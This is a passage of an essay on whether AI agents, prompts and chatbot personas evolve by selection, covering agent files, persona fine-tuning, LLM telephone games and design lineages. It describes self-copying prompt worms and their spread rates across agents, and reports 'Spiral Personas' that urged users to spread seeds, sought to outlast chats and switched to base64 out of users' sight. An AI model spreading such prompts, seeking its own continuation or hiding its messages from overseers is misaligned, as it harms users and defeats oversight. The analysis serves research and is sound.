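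The result is good evidence that text can pass useful experience to descendants, but weaker evidence of natural selection. If every agent had exactly one descendant and added one correct tip to the notes, success would rise from generation to generation even though no agent left more descendants than any other. To measure how much selection contributes, researchers could compare two populations that both pass on notes, one in which successful agents have more offspring and one in which the researchers choose the parents at random.

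An agent can also plan its mutations. One commenter expected replicating agents to work out which changes would help them operate better, then launch copies with those changes. This could speed up adaptation considerably, but it could also reduce variety if one model edits every file in the population, since that model may keep making the same kinds of change. Another commenter suggested studying which personalities such files drift towards, which would take few resources.

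### Moving a persona into new weights

Copying an agent's files to a different model takes only a moment, but it may not preserve the agent's character. *Persona self-replication experiment*, posted in April 2026 by researchers who had also written *The Artificial Self*, argues that pasting a prompt or conversation into a different model does not reliably produce the same persona. The researchers tested whether fine-tuning would help.

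They took a persona called "Awakened" from Reddit. Its prompt tells the model that it is no longer just a simulation and should "become" instead of serving. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 224 conversations, so that it favoured the persona even without the prompt. This was the parent.
2. With the persona prompt switched on, the parent discussed with another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, what a successor should preserve. Claude turned the discussion into a list of topics, behaviours and things to avoid.
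3. Claude played the user and the parent answered, which produced 50 new conversations based on the list.
4. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4o on these 50 conversations alone. They also trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights on them.

The parent and Claude chose what to pass on, but the offspring learned it from the parent's outputs, so this was distillation rather than copying agent files.

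To test the offspring, the researchers had each model rate seven descriptions of its identity from −2 to +2, without the persona prompt. Each model's score was its rating for "Awakened" minus the average of its other six ratings. The original GPT-4o scored −1.08, the parent +0.88 and the GPT-4o offspring +1.38, so the preference had passed into the new weights. Llama's score rose from +0.25 to +0.42, a small change for a test with four trials per model.

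In another test, the parent read two answers to each of 50 questions, its own and another model's, and had to say which was its own. If it could not tell them apart, it would be right about 25 times.

| Where the other answer came from | Times the parent picked its own |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o, no prompt | 50 of 50 |
| Original GPT-4o with the persona prompt | 11 of 50 |
| GPT-4o offspring, no prompt | 49 of 50 |
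| GPT-4o offspring with the persona prompt | 29 of 50 |
| Llama offspring with the persona prompt | 26 of 50 |
| The parent itself with the persona prompt | 26 of 50 |

The researchers conclude that the replication was faithful because the parent could not reliably distinguish itself from its offspring. But the parent also mistook the original GPT-4o, given only the prompt, for itself in 39 of 50 cases, more often than it did the trained offspring. When the offspring had no prompt, the parent hardly ever made this mistake. Most of what the parent recognised therefore seems to have come from the prompt. Fine-tuning changed which identity the model preferred when it had no prompt, but this test gave no sign that it made the persona more recognisable.

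The published comparisons for Llama don't include the most important one, an untrained Llama with the same prompt. The judging also depended on how the instructions were worded. Under an earlier version, the parent preferred the Llama offspring's answers to its own 74 per cent of the time, apparently because the offspring's answers were exaggerated. The researchers then rewrote the instructions.

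A commenter on eggsyntax's post pointed out that an agent that rents a leading model usually can't make useful changes to the weights. The practical way for it to pass on a character is to edit text.

### Prompts that get models to repeat them

Agent files spread when a person or a program copies them, but some text can spread through a model's output instead. A self-copying prompt is an instruction that leads a model to repeat it in what it writes, such as an email or a chat message. If another model reads that message and also repeats the instruction, the prompt is copied again. Such prompts are possible because a model receives its owner's instructions and other people's messages as one stream of text and does not always distinguish between them.

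Researchers call harmful prompts of this kind AI worms and have so far studied them in closed test systems. They tested *Morris II*, which shares its name with an internet worm of 1988, on simulated email assistants using 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), about one in five messages from affected assistants compromised a new assistant in one configuration. The study showed that such a worm is feasible, but not that one was spreading through public email.

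Later work moved from email to agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes an experiment called *Prompt Infection*, in which malicious instructions passed directly from one model to another. It also reports its own worm, which spread between different agent frameworks without human action. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,800 trials on unmodified OpenClaw agents on an isolated network, using four different models. The attack succeeded in 64.5 per cent of trials, and infections reached up to five agents in succession.

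The growth rule for weights also applies to prompts. A prompt that succeeds one time in five has to reach more than five new assistants to multiply. At ClawWorm's success rate of 64.5 per cent, reaching two is enough. That rate is worrying because an agent in a busy group chat could easily reach two others, but it comes from a network where nobody was trying to stop the worm.

The chains weakened mainly because models reworded the text as they passed it on. If each retelling has a 10 per cent chance of losing an essential part, 59 per cent of lineages still have a working prompt after five steps, and 12 per cent after twenty. A paraphrase can change every word and still work if it keeps the essential meaning. Such harmless mutations raise the amount of error a lineage can tolerate, as they do in RNA. Rewording also creates variation, and a version that models repeat more faithfully would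 lose fewer of its descendants and become more common.

### Can text be the replicator if it needs a model?

One objection to saying that 50 kilobytes of notes are what evolves is that a text file does nothing. The model plans the work, writes the commands and supplies nearly all the knowledge.

A virus has the same weakness, because it needs a host cell's machinery to reproduce. The virus that causes Covid-19 has a genome of about 30,000 letters (7.5 kilobytes at two bits a letter), a hundred-thousandth the size of the human genome. Yet it has evolved into variants that spread faster than the original, and biologists can trace their descent through changes to individual letters. The variants differ in their genomes, not in the cells that copy them.

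The same test works for agent files. If someone adds a line to SOUL.md, agents set up from that file have the line too. If the owner changes only the model, the next copy of the file stays the same. The file therefore meets Godfrey-Smith's definition of a replicator. The objection rests on confusing what it takes to build a working agent, which is mostly the model, with what makes one agent's descendants different from another's.

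Viruses also exchange genetic material. Influenza has its genome in eight pieces, and when two strains infect one cell, their offspring can have pieces from both. Agent files recombine even more freely. An owner or an agent can take a paragraph from any other agent's file, whether or not the two are related, whereas merging weights usually requires models with a common base. OpenClaw users also share skills on a public marketplace, so one skill can end up in thousands of otherwise unrelated agents. Bacteria similarly pass around small rings of DNA called plasmids, some of which make them resistant to antibiotics. When people and agents mix texts this much, a single skill or paragraph may be a better candidate for the unit of copying than the whole workspace.

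A typical assistant's files are less like a virus, because they contain no instructions to make copies. A virus's genome contains what it needs to enter cells and get itself copied. Alice's files spread because she likes BobClaw, as a variety of apple spreads because growers like the fruit. A self-copying prompt is much more like a virus, and so is a workspace with instructions for its agent to set up new servers.

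A virus can infect millions of separate hosts, but many agents rent their models from a handful of companies, any of which can refuse to serve them. An agent can avoid this by running its own model. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a laboratory worm that ran entirely on a local model, so no supplier could cut it off, but it needed hardware that could run the model. An agent may also fail to benefit from access to a better model. In Anthropic's network test, smaller models had access to a larger one, but Tom's Hardware reports that they could not meaningfully ask it for help.

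Cells of every species also translate genes by nearly the same code, so a mouse cell can make the same protein from a jellyfish gene as the jellyfish does. AI models share no such code for interpreting a sentence in SOUL.md, so "Take the initiative" may lead one model to tidy a calendar and another to email everyone in the building. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the four models differed sharply in how well they resisted the worm.

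The same file can therefore succeed on one model and fail on the next. Suppose the number of copies of a set of files grows by 20 per cent a week on one model and shrinks by 20 per cent a week on its replacement. After ten weeks on the old model, 1,000 copies have become about 6,200. Ten weeks after the company switches models, about 660 are left, even though the files haven't changed. A virus rarely faces a change like this, because its hosts' cells aren't all replaced at once.

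An agent can pass on its choice of model, because that choice is a short entry in its settings. If copies keep their parent's entry, and agents using one model leave more descendants than agents using another, the first model's name becomes more common. Selection can therefore favour one model over another without any agent copying model weights.

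## Personas and ideas that spread through people and between agents

A computer can copy an agent's files exactly, but a joke, a rumour or a chatbot character can spread without any file. Each person or model that passes one on produces a new version, which may not share a single sentence with the previous one. This makes it hard to say what the copied unit is, and some researchers doubt that there is one.

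### Memes and a third replicator

Dawkins's examples of memes included tunes, catchphrases and ways of making pots. The psychologist Susan Blackmore defines a meme as anything people copy when they imitate one another. Blackmore (2010) argues in *Temes* that a second kind of evolution began when our ancestors started to imitate. People copied skills and stories with small differences, and nobody could learn every version, so some versions spread and others disappeared.

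A meme can spread while harming the people who carry it. European courts executed an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 people for witchcraft. Blackmore (2024), in *Gene and Meme*, describes Hofhuis and Boudry's study of who gained from the witch hunts in the German city of Trier. The persecutors made no profit, the trials took much time and money, and whole communities suffered. Hofhuis and Boudry concluded that the beliefs about witches had become good at spreading without anyone designing them to be. For example, a court that believes witches meet in groups will demand names from each suspect, and every name can lead to another trial.

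In *Tremes*, Blackmore traces her idea of a third replicator, after genes and memes, to a lecture she gave in 2008. She first called it the teme, short for "technological meme", and later the treme. In a reply to critics published by the National Humanities Center (2010), she defined it as information that machines copy, vary and select, and she did not count humans as machines. At the time she thought people still did most of the varying and selecting. Her main example of a machine that did both was a search engine, which assembles a new set of pages for each request. *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009), by a former meme enthusiast, dismissed an earlier version of the argument as handwaving.

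Language models make the proposal of a distinct third replicator less speculative. According to the Royal Society of Victoria's *Memes and Tremes*, such a replicator must be copied, varied and selected independently of humans. A self-copying prompt comes close when one model rewords it and passes it to another. A chatbot character that people post on Reddit does not qualify, because it stops spreading there if they lose interest.

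### Copying or reconstruction

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that ideas spread by copying in the way genes do. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he argues that one item can lead to another that is almost identical without any inheritance between them. For example, one person's yawn sets off another's, but the two look alike because human bodies are alike, not because the second person learned the movement from the first.

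Suppose someone writes "tomatos" on a shopping list. A photocopier reproduces the mistake, but a person copying the list by hand will probably write "tomatoes" because they know the word. After ten people have copied the list in turn, it still says "tomatoes", but only because each of them already knew the spelling. The text is stable even though the misspelling, the variation that distinguished the original list, was not heritable.

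Researchers who share Sperber's view use the term "attractor" for a form that people's versions of an idea tend towards. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* points out that the causes include anything that makes some changes more likely than others, so a non-psychological factor such as a website's length limit could count as well as a reader's poor memory. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, adds that people take up ideas mainly through argument, communication and trust in particular speakers. None of these necessarily has the function of copying ideas faithfully.

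Natural selection does not need perfect copying. Gil-White, in *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, thinks that defenders and critics of memes both overemphasize replication. Inheritance can be cultural, according to both Lewontin and *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*. Selection can work even if people reconstruct everything they hear, as long as what they hear affects which version they reconstruct.

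Suppose a rumour about a closed bridge has two versions. In one the bridge needs repairs, and in the other it is about to collapse. Nobody remembers the exact words, but 95 per cent of people pass on the version they heard, and the rest switch to the other. People repeat the collapse version 20 per cent more often than the repair version. Its share of all retellings then settles at about 77 per cent, whatever share it started with. If people chose a version at random regardless of what they had heard, its share would stay at 50 per cent.

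*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) distinguishes three nested kinds of model. In an evolutionary model, the mix of types in a population changes over time for any reason. In a selectional model, it changes because some types leave more descendants. In a replicative model, those descendants are also copies. The paper says that selectional models have brought substantial progress but leave out how people construct what they pass on. Scott-Phillips writes that both schools accept that people reconstruct what they pass on, but disagree about how much this matters. With language models, researchers can measure how much it matters by running the same chain of retellings hundreds of times.

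### Telephone games between language models

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) adapted an experiment that psychologists have used since 1932, in which each participant passes a story on to the next. They gave a model a human-written text and told it to rephrase, take inspiration from or continue the text. Another instance of the model received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. They ran five chains for each combination of six models, three instructions and 20 starting texts, or 1,800 chains in total.

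The study measured four properties of each text. Toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, quickly fell almost to zero. Positivity changed little when models only had to rephrase, but shifted more under the looser instructions. GPT-3.5 shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. Reading difficulty could stay about the same after one rewrite but change dramatically over many.

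The toxicity of a single rewrite was a poor guide to toxicity later in the chain. When models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B produced less toxic writing than Llama3-8B at the first step, but by the ninth step Llama3-8B's writing was much less toxic.

To locate the attractors, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of a chain from its value in the starting text:

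final value = *I* + *s* × starting value

If *s* is between 0 and 1, repeated chains approach *I*/(1 − *s*), which is the attractor's position. Its strength is 1 − *s*. If *I* is 300 characters and *s* is 0.4, the attractor is at 500 characters. A text of 1,000 characters shrinks to 700 after one chain and 580 after a second, while a text of 200 characters grows to 380 and then 452.

The slope *s* resembles the parent-child slope that breeders use to estimate heritability, except that it covers 50 generations. If every step has the same effect, a slope of 0.4 over the whole chain means about 0.98 per step. Each text would then closely resemble the one before it, even though most of the original difference disappears by the end. At 600 characters, the pull towards 500 would be less than 2 characters per step. Readers could cancel it by passing on texts that averaged only 2 characters longer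 than the rest.

So selection can still work against an attractor, but it has to be strong enough to overcome it. Toxicity fell so fast that only very strong selection could have kept it high. Attraction is stronger when instructions are looser, so an idea is more likely to survive among agents that summarise each other's messages than among agents that write freely in response to them.

Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. This is less impressive than it sounds, because any fitted line with a slope between −1 and 1 has an attractor. Such a line also has only one, whereas texts rewritten by two of the Llama models ended up in two clusters, one more positive than the other. If the starting text affects which cluster a chain ends in, selection could favour one cluster over the other, as with the two versions of the rumour.

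The experiment included no selection, since every text had exactly one successor. In the main runs, all the agents in a chain used the same model, and the newest of these models dates from 2024. The numbers may differ for current models, though the method would still work.

*Searching for Structure* (2024) reports a different kind of chain, in which models learned an invented language. The first generation started with random words for coloured shapes, and each later generation learned only part of the language. In one language from the study, the words for two shapes end in "pepi" and the words for three end in "pitite". A learner that has seen "ginupepi" and "ginupitite" can work out words it never saw. Random words have no such pattern, so a learner that misses one cannot work it out. The language became easier to pass on because the learners kept reshaping it, so reconstruction can itself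 produce what looks like adaptation.

### The Spiral Personas

In 2025, some chatbot users began saying that they had "awakened" their AI. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Lopez (2025) described hundreds of these users' posts and named the AI characters Spiral Personas. These personas claimed to be self-aware and wrote at length about spirals, recursion and consciousness, often with alchemical symbols. Many urged their users to help other AIs awaken. Lopez called this mixture of ideas Spiralism.

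Lopez found almost nothing like this before January 2025, a few cases in the following months, and a surge at the start of April. Most cases began with GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time. A typical user first introduced the persona on Reddit, with a short preface and a long statement that the persona had written. Over the next months, the user posted less about their old interests, and the AI wrote more and more of the posts. By July, some accounts posted almost nothing but AI text. The activity declined in August, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, but the company brought the model back within days after users protested.

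Pairs of users and personas, which call themselves "dyads", spread two main kinds of text. A seed is a short prompt meant to produce a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. A spore is a longer record of a particular persona, which lets a user restore that persona in a new chat or move it to another company's model. Some dyads also published manifestos, hoping they would enter the training data of future models.

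A full cycle begins when a user finds a seed on Reddit and pastes it into a chatbot. The model produces a persona, the persona suggests a project, and the user posts a new seed for others to find. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced the right sort of persona. In a comment on the post, one user described having a persona condense itself into a short "personality sigil". The user pasted this into Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, and reported that the same persona appeared each time, though nobody else checked whether the personas matched. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to drop the character. The user also described having been in a state much like mania for months.

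### What a trawl through Reddit can show

Lopez gathered the cases by hand from hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, recorded 115 of them, and guessed that between 2,000 and tens of thousands of people were affected. Lopez put ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million, so 10,000 cases would be about one user in 19,000. The posts are good evidence that the pattern existed and that people passed seeds around, but weak evidence of how common it was, because the sample leaves out anyone who talked to such a persona and never posted about it.

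The posts also can't show what caused each case. Lopez names drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but had no comparison group of similar people who used ChatGPT without such a persona emerging. Lopez believed that the personas had started their users' inflated sense of importance. Several commenters thought it more likely that the chatbots had reinforced a belief the users already held. Chat transcripts might settle this, but Lopez found very few.

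The timing raises doubts about contagion. Lopez attributes the April surge mainly to an update to GPT-4o on 27 March, which reached all its users at about the same time. If that is right, the first wave came mainly from a shared cause, like food poisoning at a wedding, rather than building up from a few early cases. Seeds could still have spread the pattern afterwards.

It is also unclear how much information a seed transmits. A commenter compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. A prion transmits little information, because the other protein already had the potential to fold that way. Similarly, a model may already have a tendency towards mystical talk that almost any suitable prompt can set off. This is Sperber's objection applied to seeds, and some of Lopez's evidence supports it. Many users were upset to find that other people had the same "insights",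 and assumed theirs had been stolen. Lopez reads this as a sign that the themes arose independently.

Personas that use similar language may not have arrived at it independently. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), by a pseudonymous blogger, points out that the models learned from largely the same text and that users then shared posts with each other. When many personas describe the gap between chats as an "ache", the word could come from their common training data or from Reddit. The blogger suggests testing this by asking models from before the surge neutral questions about the end of a chat, and by training two otherwise identical models, one with Spiralist text and one without.

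In one informal test of how well meaning survives, Lopez asked several models to translate a persona's message written in emoji and other symbols. Most of the translations involved cycles, awareness and community, but the details differed widely. Kimi K2's translation was advice on protecting human imagination while using AI, and Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the message had no meaning. Lopez judged the fidelity rather poor.

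Researchers could test whether seeds carry heritable variation by writing pairs of seeds that differ in one respect, such as whether the persona prefers secrecy or publicity. They would run each seed in fresh chats, ask the resulting persona to write a new seed, and repeat this for several generations. If the difference lasted, the text would be transmitting it. If both lines ended up with the same persona, the seeds would mostly be triggering a persona the model already tends to produce.

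### Is the persona or the meme the replicator?

Lopez regards the persona as the agent in these cases and the model as little more than what it runs on, mainly because the behaviour often continues after a user moves to another company's model. Lopez considers several interpretations, including that the personas are friends in need of help or that they are making a clumsy first attempt at a takeover. Lopez thinks it most likely that the personas are mostly not malicious, but that their behaviour has become parasitic without anyone planning it.

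In February 2026, Raymond Douglas argued in *Persona Parasitology* that the replicator is instead a pattern of information that can exist in both people and models. On this view, the persona is a symptom of the pattern, as a cough is a symptom of a cold. A person under a persona's influence is clearly not the parasite, and Douglas thinks the AI isn't either.

Judging whether a persona is safe requires looking at what happens to its users as well as at what it says. Suppose one version of a seed produces a persona that is sincerely afraid of the chat ending and begs its user to save it, while another produces a persona that accepts the end calmly. Users save and share the first version more often, so it spreads, even if they lose sleep and friends caring for the persona. In Douglas's view, a persona can be kind and sincere while the pattern that produces it harms people, and selection may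 even favour such patterns.

Douglas seems right about the replicator. In Hull's terms, the persona is part of the interactor, because it talks to the user and whether anyone copies the text depends on its success. But Lopez's claim is mainly about which part behaves like an agent, so the two views conflict less than they appear to. The anonymous blogger adds that the model partly determines which personas appear, since GPT-4o started most of the cases while other models mainly kept them going.

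The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Lopez's account leaves out the people. An account of Christianity that described Bibles infecting their readers, without mentioning what those readers believe, would not explain why Christians spread the Bible. Similarly, someone who believes that a chatbot is a suffering mind may post its messages out of kindness. Another commenter replied that claims of sentience can help a text spread whether or not they are true. nostalgebraist agreed but pointed out that this is still a claim about psychology. The objection is hard to answer because nobody can predict which seeds will spread without knowing why people respond to them.

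Other critics doubt that the process is Darwinian. One commenter on Douglas's post argued that training produces the personas, and that weights have no reproductive cycle with copying errors on which selection could act. This is a good point about weights, but not about seeds, which people and models copy and alter. A stronger objection came from a commenter who thought that GPT-4o had simply learned that vague spiritual talk keeps certain users engaged. If that is right, the seeds do not cause the pattern, and it should disappear along with the model. The commenter claimed, without giving figures, that new cases stopped forming at scale once GPT-4o was gone. If so, few of the seeds could have sustained the pattern without that model.

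A third critic said that AI systems can improve a message deliberately, without selection. Douglas replied that deliberate improvement and selection can work together. People developed safe ways of preparing food without knowing why they worked, because groups with better habits did better. He tentatively expects a single model's reasoning to explore only a small part of what many users and models try together.

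### How the route of transmission affects harm

A parasite that takes more from its host may reproduce faster, but it loses its means of spreading if the host dies too early. Biologists expect the best balance to depend on how the parasite moves between hosts. Douglas applies this reasoning to four routes by which a persona's pattern might spread.

| Route | What the pattern needs from the user | Harm to users that selection might allow |
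|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship with a chatbot | To keep coming back for months | Low, and possibly some benefit |
| Posts on Reddit, Discord and similar sites | To stay well enough to post | Higher |
| Text that enters the training data of later models | To upload the text once | Highest |
| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | No selection against harm, so hard to predict |

Whether a mild or an intense persona spreads more can depend on how it spreads. In a hypothetical example, a user stays with a mild persona for 50 weeks but is exhausted by an intense one after four. Suppose a persona spreads when its user persuades a friend, and the chance of success each week is 5 per cent for the mild persona and 20 per cent for the intense one. The mild persona then gains 2.5 new users on average over the whole period, and the intense one gains 0.8. Now suppose it spreads through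 pages uploaded for future training, and the user posts one page a week with the mild persona and 40 with the intense one. The mild persona then leaves 50 pages and the intense one leaves 160.

Three parasitologists read Douglas's argument and found it broadly sensible as parasitology, but whether it fits chatbots depends on assumptions that nobody has measured. Seeds would have to differ in how much harm they do, new seeds would have to inherit the difference, and selection would need enough generations. A seed on Reddit might produce another within days, but a manifesto can do so only after a company trains and releases a new model. Selection therefore has the fewest chances to act on the training route, which may allow the most harm.

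Douglas notes that a user's breakdown could attract attention on platforms and so help the pattern spread, but a visibly unwell person may also persuade fewer people. We can't tell from parasitology which effect is larger.

### Predictions for late 2026

Douglas made four predictions so that others could test whether the comparison with parasites is useful. One was that the patterns would split into distinct strains within about a year, some suited to long relationships and others to fast spread on particular sites. He would count it as evidence against his view if they still looked alike in late 2026, or if the same personas used several routes at once. The cases from 2025 fit this prediction poorly. Lopez describes dyads that kept up a close relationship, posted seeds and wrote for future training data, all within a few months. But these cases came before Douglas wrote, and he expected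 the specialisation to come later.

Douglas also predicted that features which help the pattern spread would persist, such as the wish to continue after a chat ends and the campaign for AI rights, while spirals and alchemical symbols would be more likely to be replaced by other imagery. Earlier AI writing offers some support. A commenter on Lopez's post had collected passages about self-awareness from older models, including one from Llama 2 that he posted in September 2023. These passages also dwell on self-awareness and recursion, but their common images include black holes, holograms and spiders' webs. However, this is one person's collection, and he was looking for such passages. Texts in the telephone experiments also converged with no selection at all, so the persistence of some features would not be enough to support Douglas. The features that last would have to be the ones that get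 people to pass the text on.

Douglas expected that if AI companies tried to suppress the personas, versions that evade detection would appear within months. Lopez had already seen two personas switch to base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, so their users probably could no longer follow the conversation. But the personas seem to have adopted the code during a single chat, which is closer to planning than to selection. A better test would be whether seeds that avoid a filter become more common after a company introduces it. If new cases did end after GPT-4o was withdrawn, as reported, that counts against the prediction, because replacing the model worked where Douglas expected evasion.

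Douglas was least sure of the last prediction, that there would be more mild cases of harm that nobody hears about, still some severe ones, and fewer in between. Public posts can't test this, because severe cases attract attention and mild ones mostly stay private. Researchers would need to ask a random sample of chatbot users the same questions about sleep, work and friendships at least twice, some months apart.

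## Selection without a single copied unit: parts, designs and human–AI wholes

The two versions of the bridge rumour could compete even though nobody repeated either word for word. AI systems might likewise evolve without any file or text passing intact from one generation to the next. Or the thing that evolves might be smaller than a system, such as a tool, or larger, such as a product line or a person together with an AI assistant.

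### Resemblance without exact copying

Godfrey-Smith argues that replicators are only one way to meet Lewontin's inheritance condition. Selection only requires that parents and offspring resemble each other more than random pairs from the same population do. In a sexual species, selection for running speed works even though a child can differ a great deal from both parents.

Suppose a hundred potters each learned by looking at a teacher's pot and making one like it. Nobody measures anything, so each new pot is usually about a centimetre too tall or too short, and its shape and glaze are slightly different too. Customers like tall pots, so only the fifty potters with the tallest pots can afford apprentices, and each takes two. The average height then grows by roughly a centimetre per generation. If the first pots were 20 centimetres tall, those made twenty generations later are about 40, although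 no potter made an exact copy of any part of a pot. If the apprentices had ignored their teachers' pots, the average would have stayed at 20.

Nothing here counts as a gene by Williams's rule, because every copy is altered. Selection still works, because a tall pot copied with a small error is still tall. A small error is more likely to break computer code, as Hintze's broken genomes showed.

The philosopher Jim Griesemer proposed that biologists base their theory on reproduction instead of replication. In his account, offspring need not resemble their parent, but they must contain some of its material, as happens when a cell divides. Godfrey-Smith objects that this leaves out retroviruses. A retrovirus's sequence goes from RNA to DNA and back to RNA, and the infected cell makes a new coat for each virus, so no material from the parent ends up in the descendant. Sending a weights file to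 another server likewise moves no part of the old disc, so Griesemer's account would exclude almost everything in AI that anyone would want to call reproduction.

A lineage can also alternate between two forms. A young bird hears a song, the song changes the connections in its brain, and years later the bird sings it to others. A change in either the sound or the brain can reach the next generation. Godfrey-Smith still regards birdsong as a good candidate for a replicator. But the more causes contribute to a resemblance, the less sense it makes to attribute it to any one structure. In the most complicated cases, he thinks we can say only that the whole life cycle passes on variation.

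### A model designed by its predecessor

Distillation alternates between forms much as birdsong does, from weights to text and back to weights. Copying would be harder to trace if a company asked its current model to design the next one. The old model might propose the new one's structure, select its training data, write the training code and grade early versions, while engineers overruled some of its choices. The new model would start from random weights, might contain none of its predecessor's code, and might be trained on nothing its predecessor wrote.

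The new model could still resemble its predecessor. If the old model tends to present doubtful results as certain, it may give confident answers high grades and keep confident texts in the training data. The new model then learns to overstate its results too. The trait passes through many small choices, and no single file carries it. In Hintze's experiments, by contrast, one could always identify the text or weights that a child had received.

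Researchers could test for this kind of inheritance by having ten models each design four successors, with the same budget and raw data. They would assign engineers to the projects at random, because a team that likes confident answers would otherwise produce confident models in every generation. They would then give all forty successors the same test of how often they overstate their results. If successors of the same designer were no more alike than successors of different designers, there would be no inheritance for selection to act on. Otherwise, plotting the successors' scores against their designers' would give the heritability, as it would for fine-tuned models.

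### Parts that move between systems

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) expect that systems may soon emerge "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions" can evolve. They discuss "plug-and-play" evolution, in which a system gains an ability by taking in a ready-made part. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to the way bacteria can pick up genes from other lineages. An AI system could similarly find and add the code it needs. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* mentions adapters, merged models and public code libraries as existing sources of parts. It also compares the process to cancer, which reuses programs the body already has.

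The argument is mainly about speed. If an agent needs three improvements, and each has a 1 per cent chance of arising in a given lineage within a year, a lineage that has to produce all three itself has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so that year. Among 300 lineages, however, there is an 86 per cent chance that all three improvements arise somewhere, and a lineage that can borrow from the others can then collect them. This assumes that the three still work when combined.

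*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) applies the comparison to tools such as calculators and database interfaces. It treats the description of a tool as a plasmid and writes the acquisition as

Agent_new = Agent_old ◁ ToolSchema

The symbol ◁ means that the tool's inputs and outputs connect to the agent's own, so the two exchange information. The agent loads the tool's description from a registry into its prompt and can drop it later, much as a bacterium can lose a plasmid, which biologists call "curing".

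An agent that loads a tool has not necessarily helped the tool reproduce. If a thousand agents load a calculator from one registry and none passes it on, their copies are dead ends in Dawkins's sense, like the DNA in the hen's wing. The lineage continues through the registry's file and the altered versions that developers make from it. An agent that edits a skill and posts the new version for others does produce a descendant. Training methods reproduce more like birdsong. An engineer reads a description, writes a program that follows it, and may publish an improved description, which other engineers use to write their own programs.

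Borrowed genes often work badly in a new host. *Plug-and-play evolution of the Klebsiella pneumoniae capsule locus enables serotype exchange* lists regulatory conflicts, metabolic imbalances and incompatible structures among the possible problems, and notes that biologists think lasting success is rare. The same gene can help one bacterium and harm another, depending on the rest of the genome. Some hosts need further mutations before they can carry it without much harm. LMU Munich's *How bacteria domesticate foreign DNA* (2026) calls gene transfer a "double-edged sword" for this reason.

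Software has similar problems, but developers can deal with them more easily. Suppose a search tool raises the share of completed tasks by 10 points in eight agents out of ten and lowers it by 20 points in the other two, for an average gain of 4 points. Developers can try the tool in each agent and remove it from the two where performance drops, whereas a bacterium that receives an unsuitable gene may die of it. Selection among parts could therefore work better in AI than in bacteria, provided developers test for the effects that matter.

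The case for treating parts as copied units is strong for code and skills, which people already copy separately from the systems that use them. It would be weaker if a part's success in one group of systems did not help predict its success in the next, because success would then depend on particular combinations of parts. It would fail for parts that are always copied together, because selection could not act on them separately.

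### Designs and product lines

A company can replace its chatbot's weights, code and training data within a year and still sell the chatbot under the same name. It usually also keeps a description of how the chatbot should behave, the tests new versions must pass, and many of the customers. On the second proposal, the chatbot's design evolves, and each set of weights is like the body of an organism in one generation. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes hammers similarly. Their design changes in response to function, appearance, cost and usefulness, and people pass it on through ordinary cultural exchange.

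Firms and customers select among AI designs, and they can judge only what they see. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* predicts that developers will select mainly for cognitive ability, as measured by benchmarks. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), an answer to the philosopher Maarten Boudry, Müller and colleagues call such evaluation "phenotypic" and warn that it can miss rare failures. A fault that appears in one conversation in 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 1,000 tests. A design with the fault would then look as good as one without it.

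Reproduction is harder to define for a design. A firm that updates one assistant ten times still has one assistant. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, calls this "persistence without descent". The assistant may improve, because each version keeps what earlier ones gained, but it does not multiply. If it wins over a rival's customers, the firm runs more copies of the weights, which reproduces the weights file. The design itself reproduces when it gives rise to two designs that then develop separately, for instance when a firm turns a general assistant into one product for programmers and another for doctors. A rival that imitates the assistant also creates a descendant of the design.

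Suppose a market has ten terse assistants and ten chatty ones. Firms drop eight of the terse products and two of the chatty ones, and each of the ten survivors then leads to one new product. If each new product resembles its parent, the market ends up with sixteen chatty assistants and four terse ones. If every firm instead reads the same survey and makes its new product chatty, there are eighteen chatty assistants and two terse ones. Chattiness spreads in both cases, but the new products inherit it from the old ones only in the first.

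If a firm's new products resembled its competitors' latest releases more than its own earlier products, that would count against treating designs as units. The small number of products is another difficulty. With twenty on the market, one or two bankruptcies could change the average for reasons unrelated to any design. The idea of an evolving design is also redundant where copied weights or prompts already explain the resemblance. It is most useful when a product keeps its character after a firm has replaced both.

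### How groups become individuals

The third proposal is that humans and AI could evolve together as one unit. Biologists call such a change an evolutionary transition in individuality, in which things that once reproduced separately come to reproduce as a whole and selection begins to act on that whole. In a fraternal transition the members are relatives, like the cells that became the first animals. In an egalitarian transition they are unrelated, like the two ancient microbes that combined to form the complex cells of animals and plants.

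It is hard to explain how groups start to reproduce, because selection among groups could improve group reproduction only once groups already reproduce. Rainey thinks the environment can supply what is missing, as scaffolding holds up an arch until the arch can support itself. He imagines microbes that form mats around reeds in a pond. When one mat sinks, cells from another colonise the empty reed and start a similar mat there. The mats have become parents and offspring only because of how the reeds are arranged and how cells move between them.

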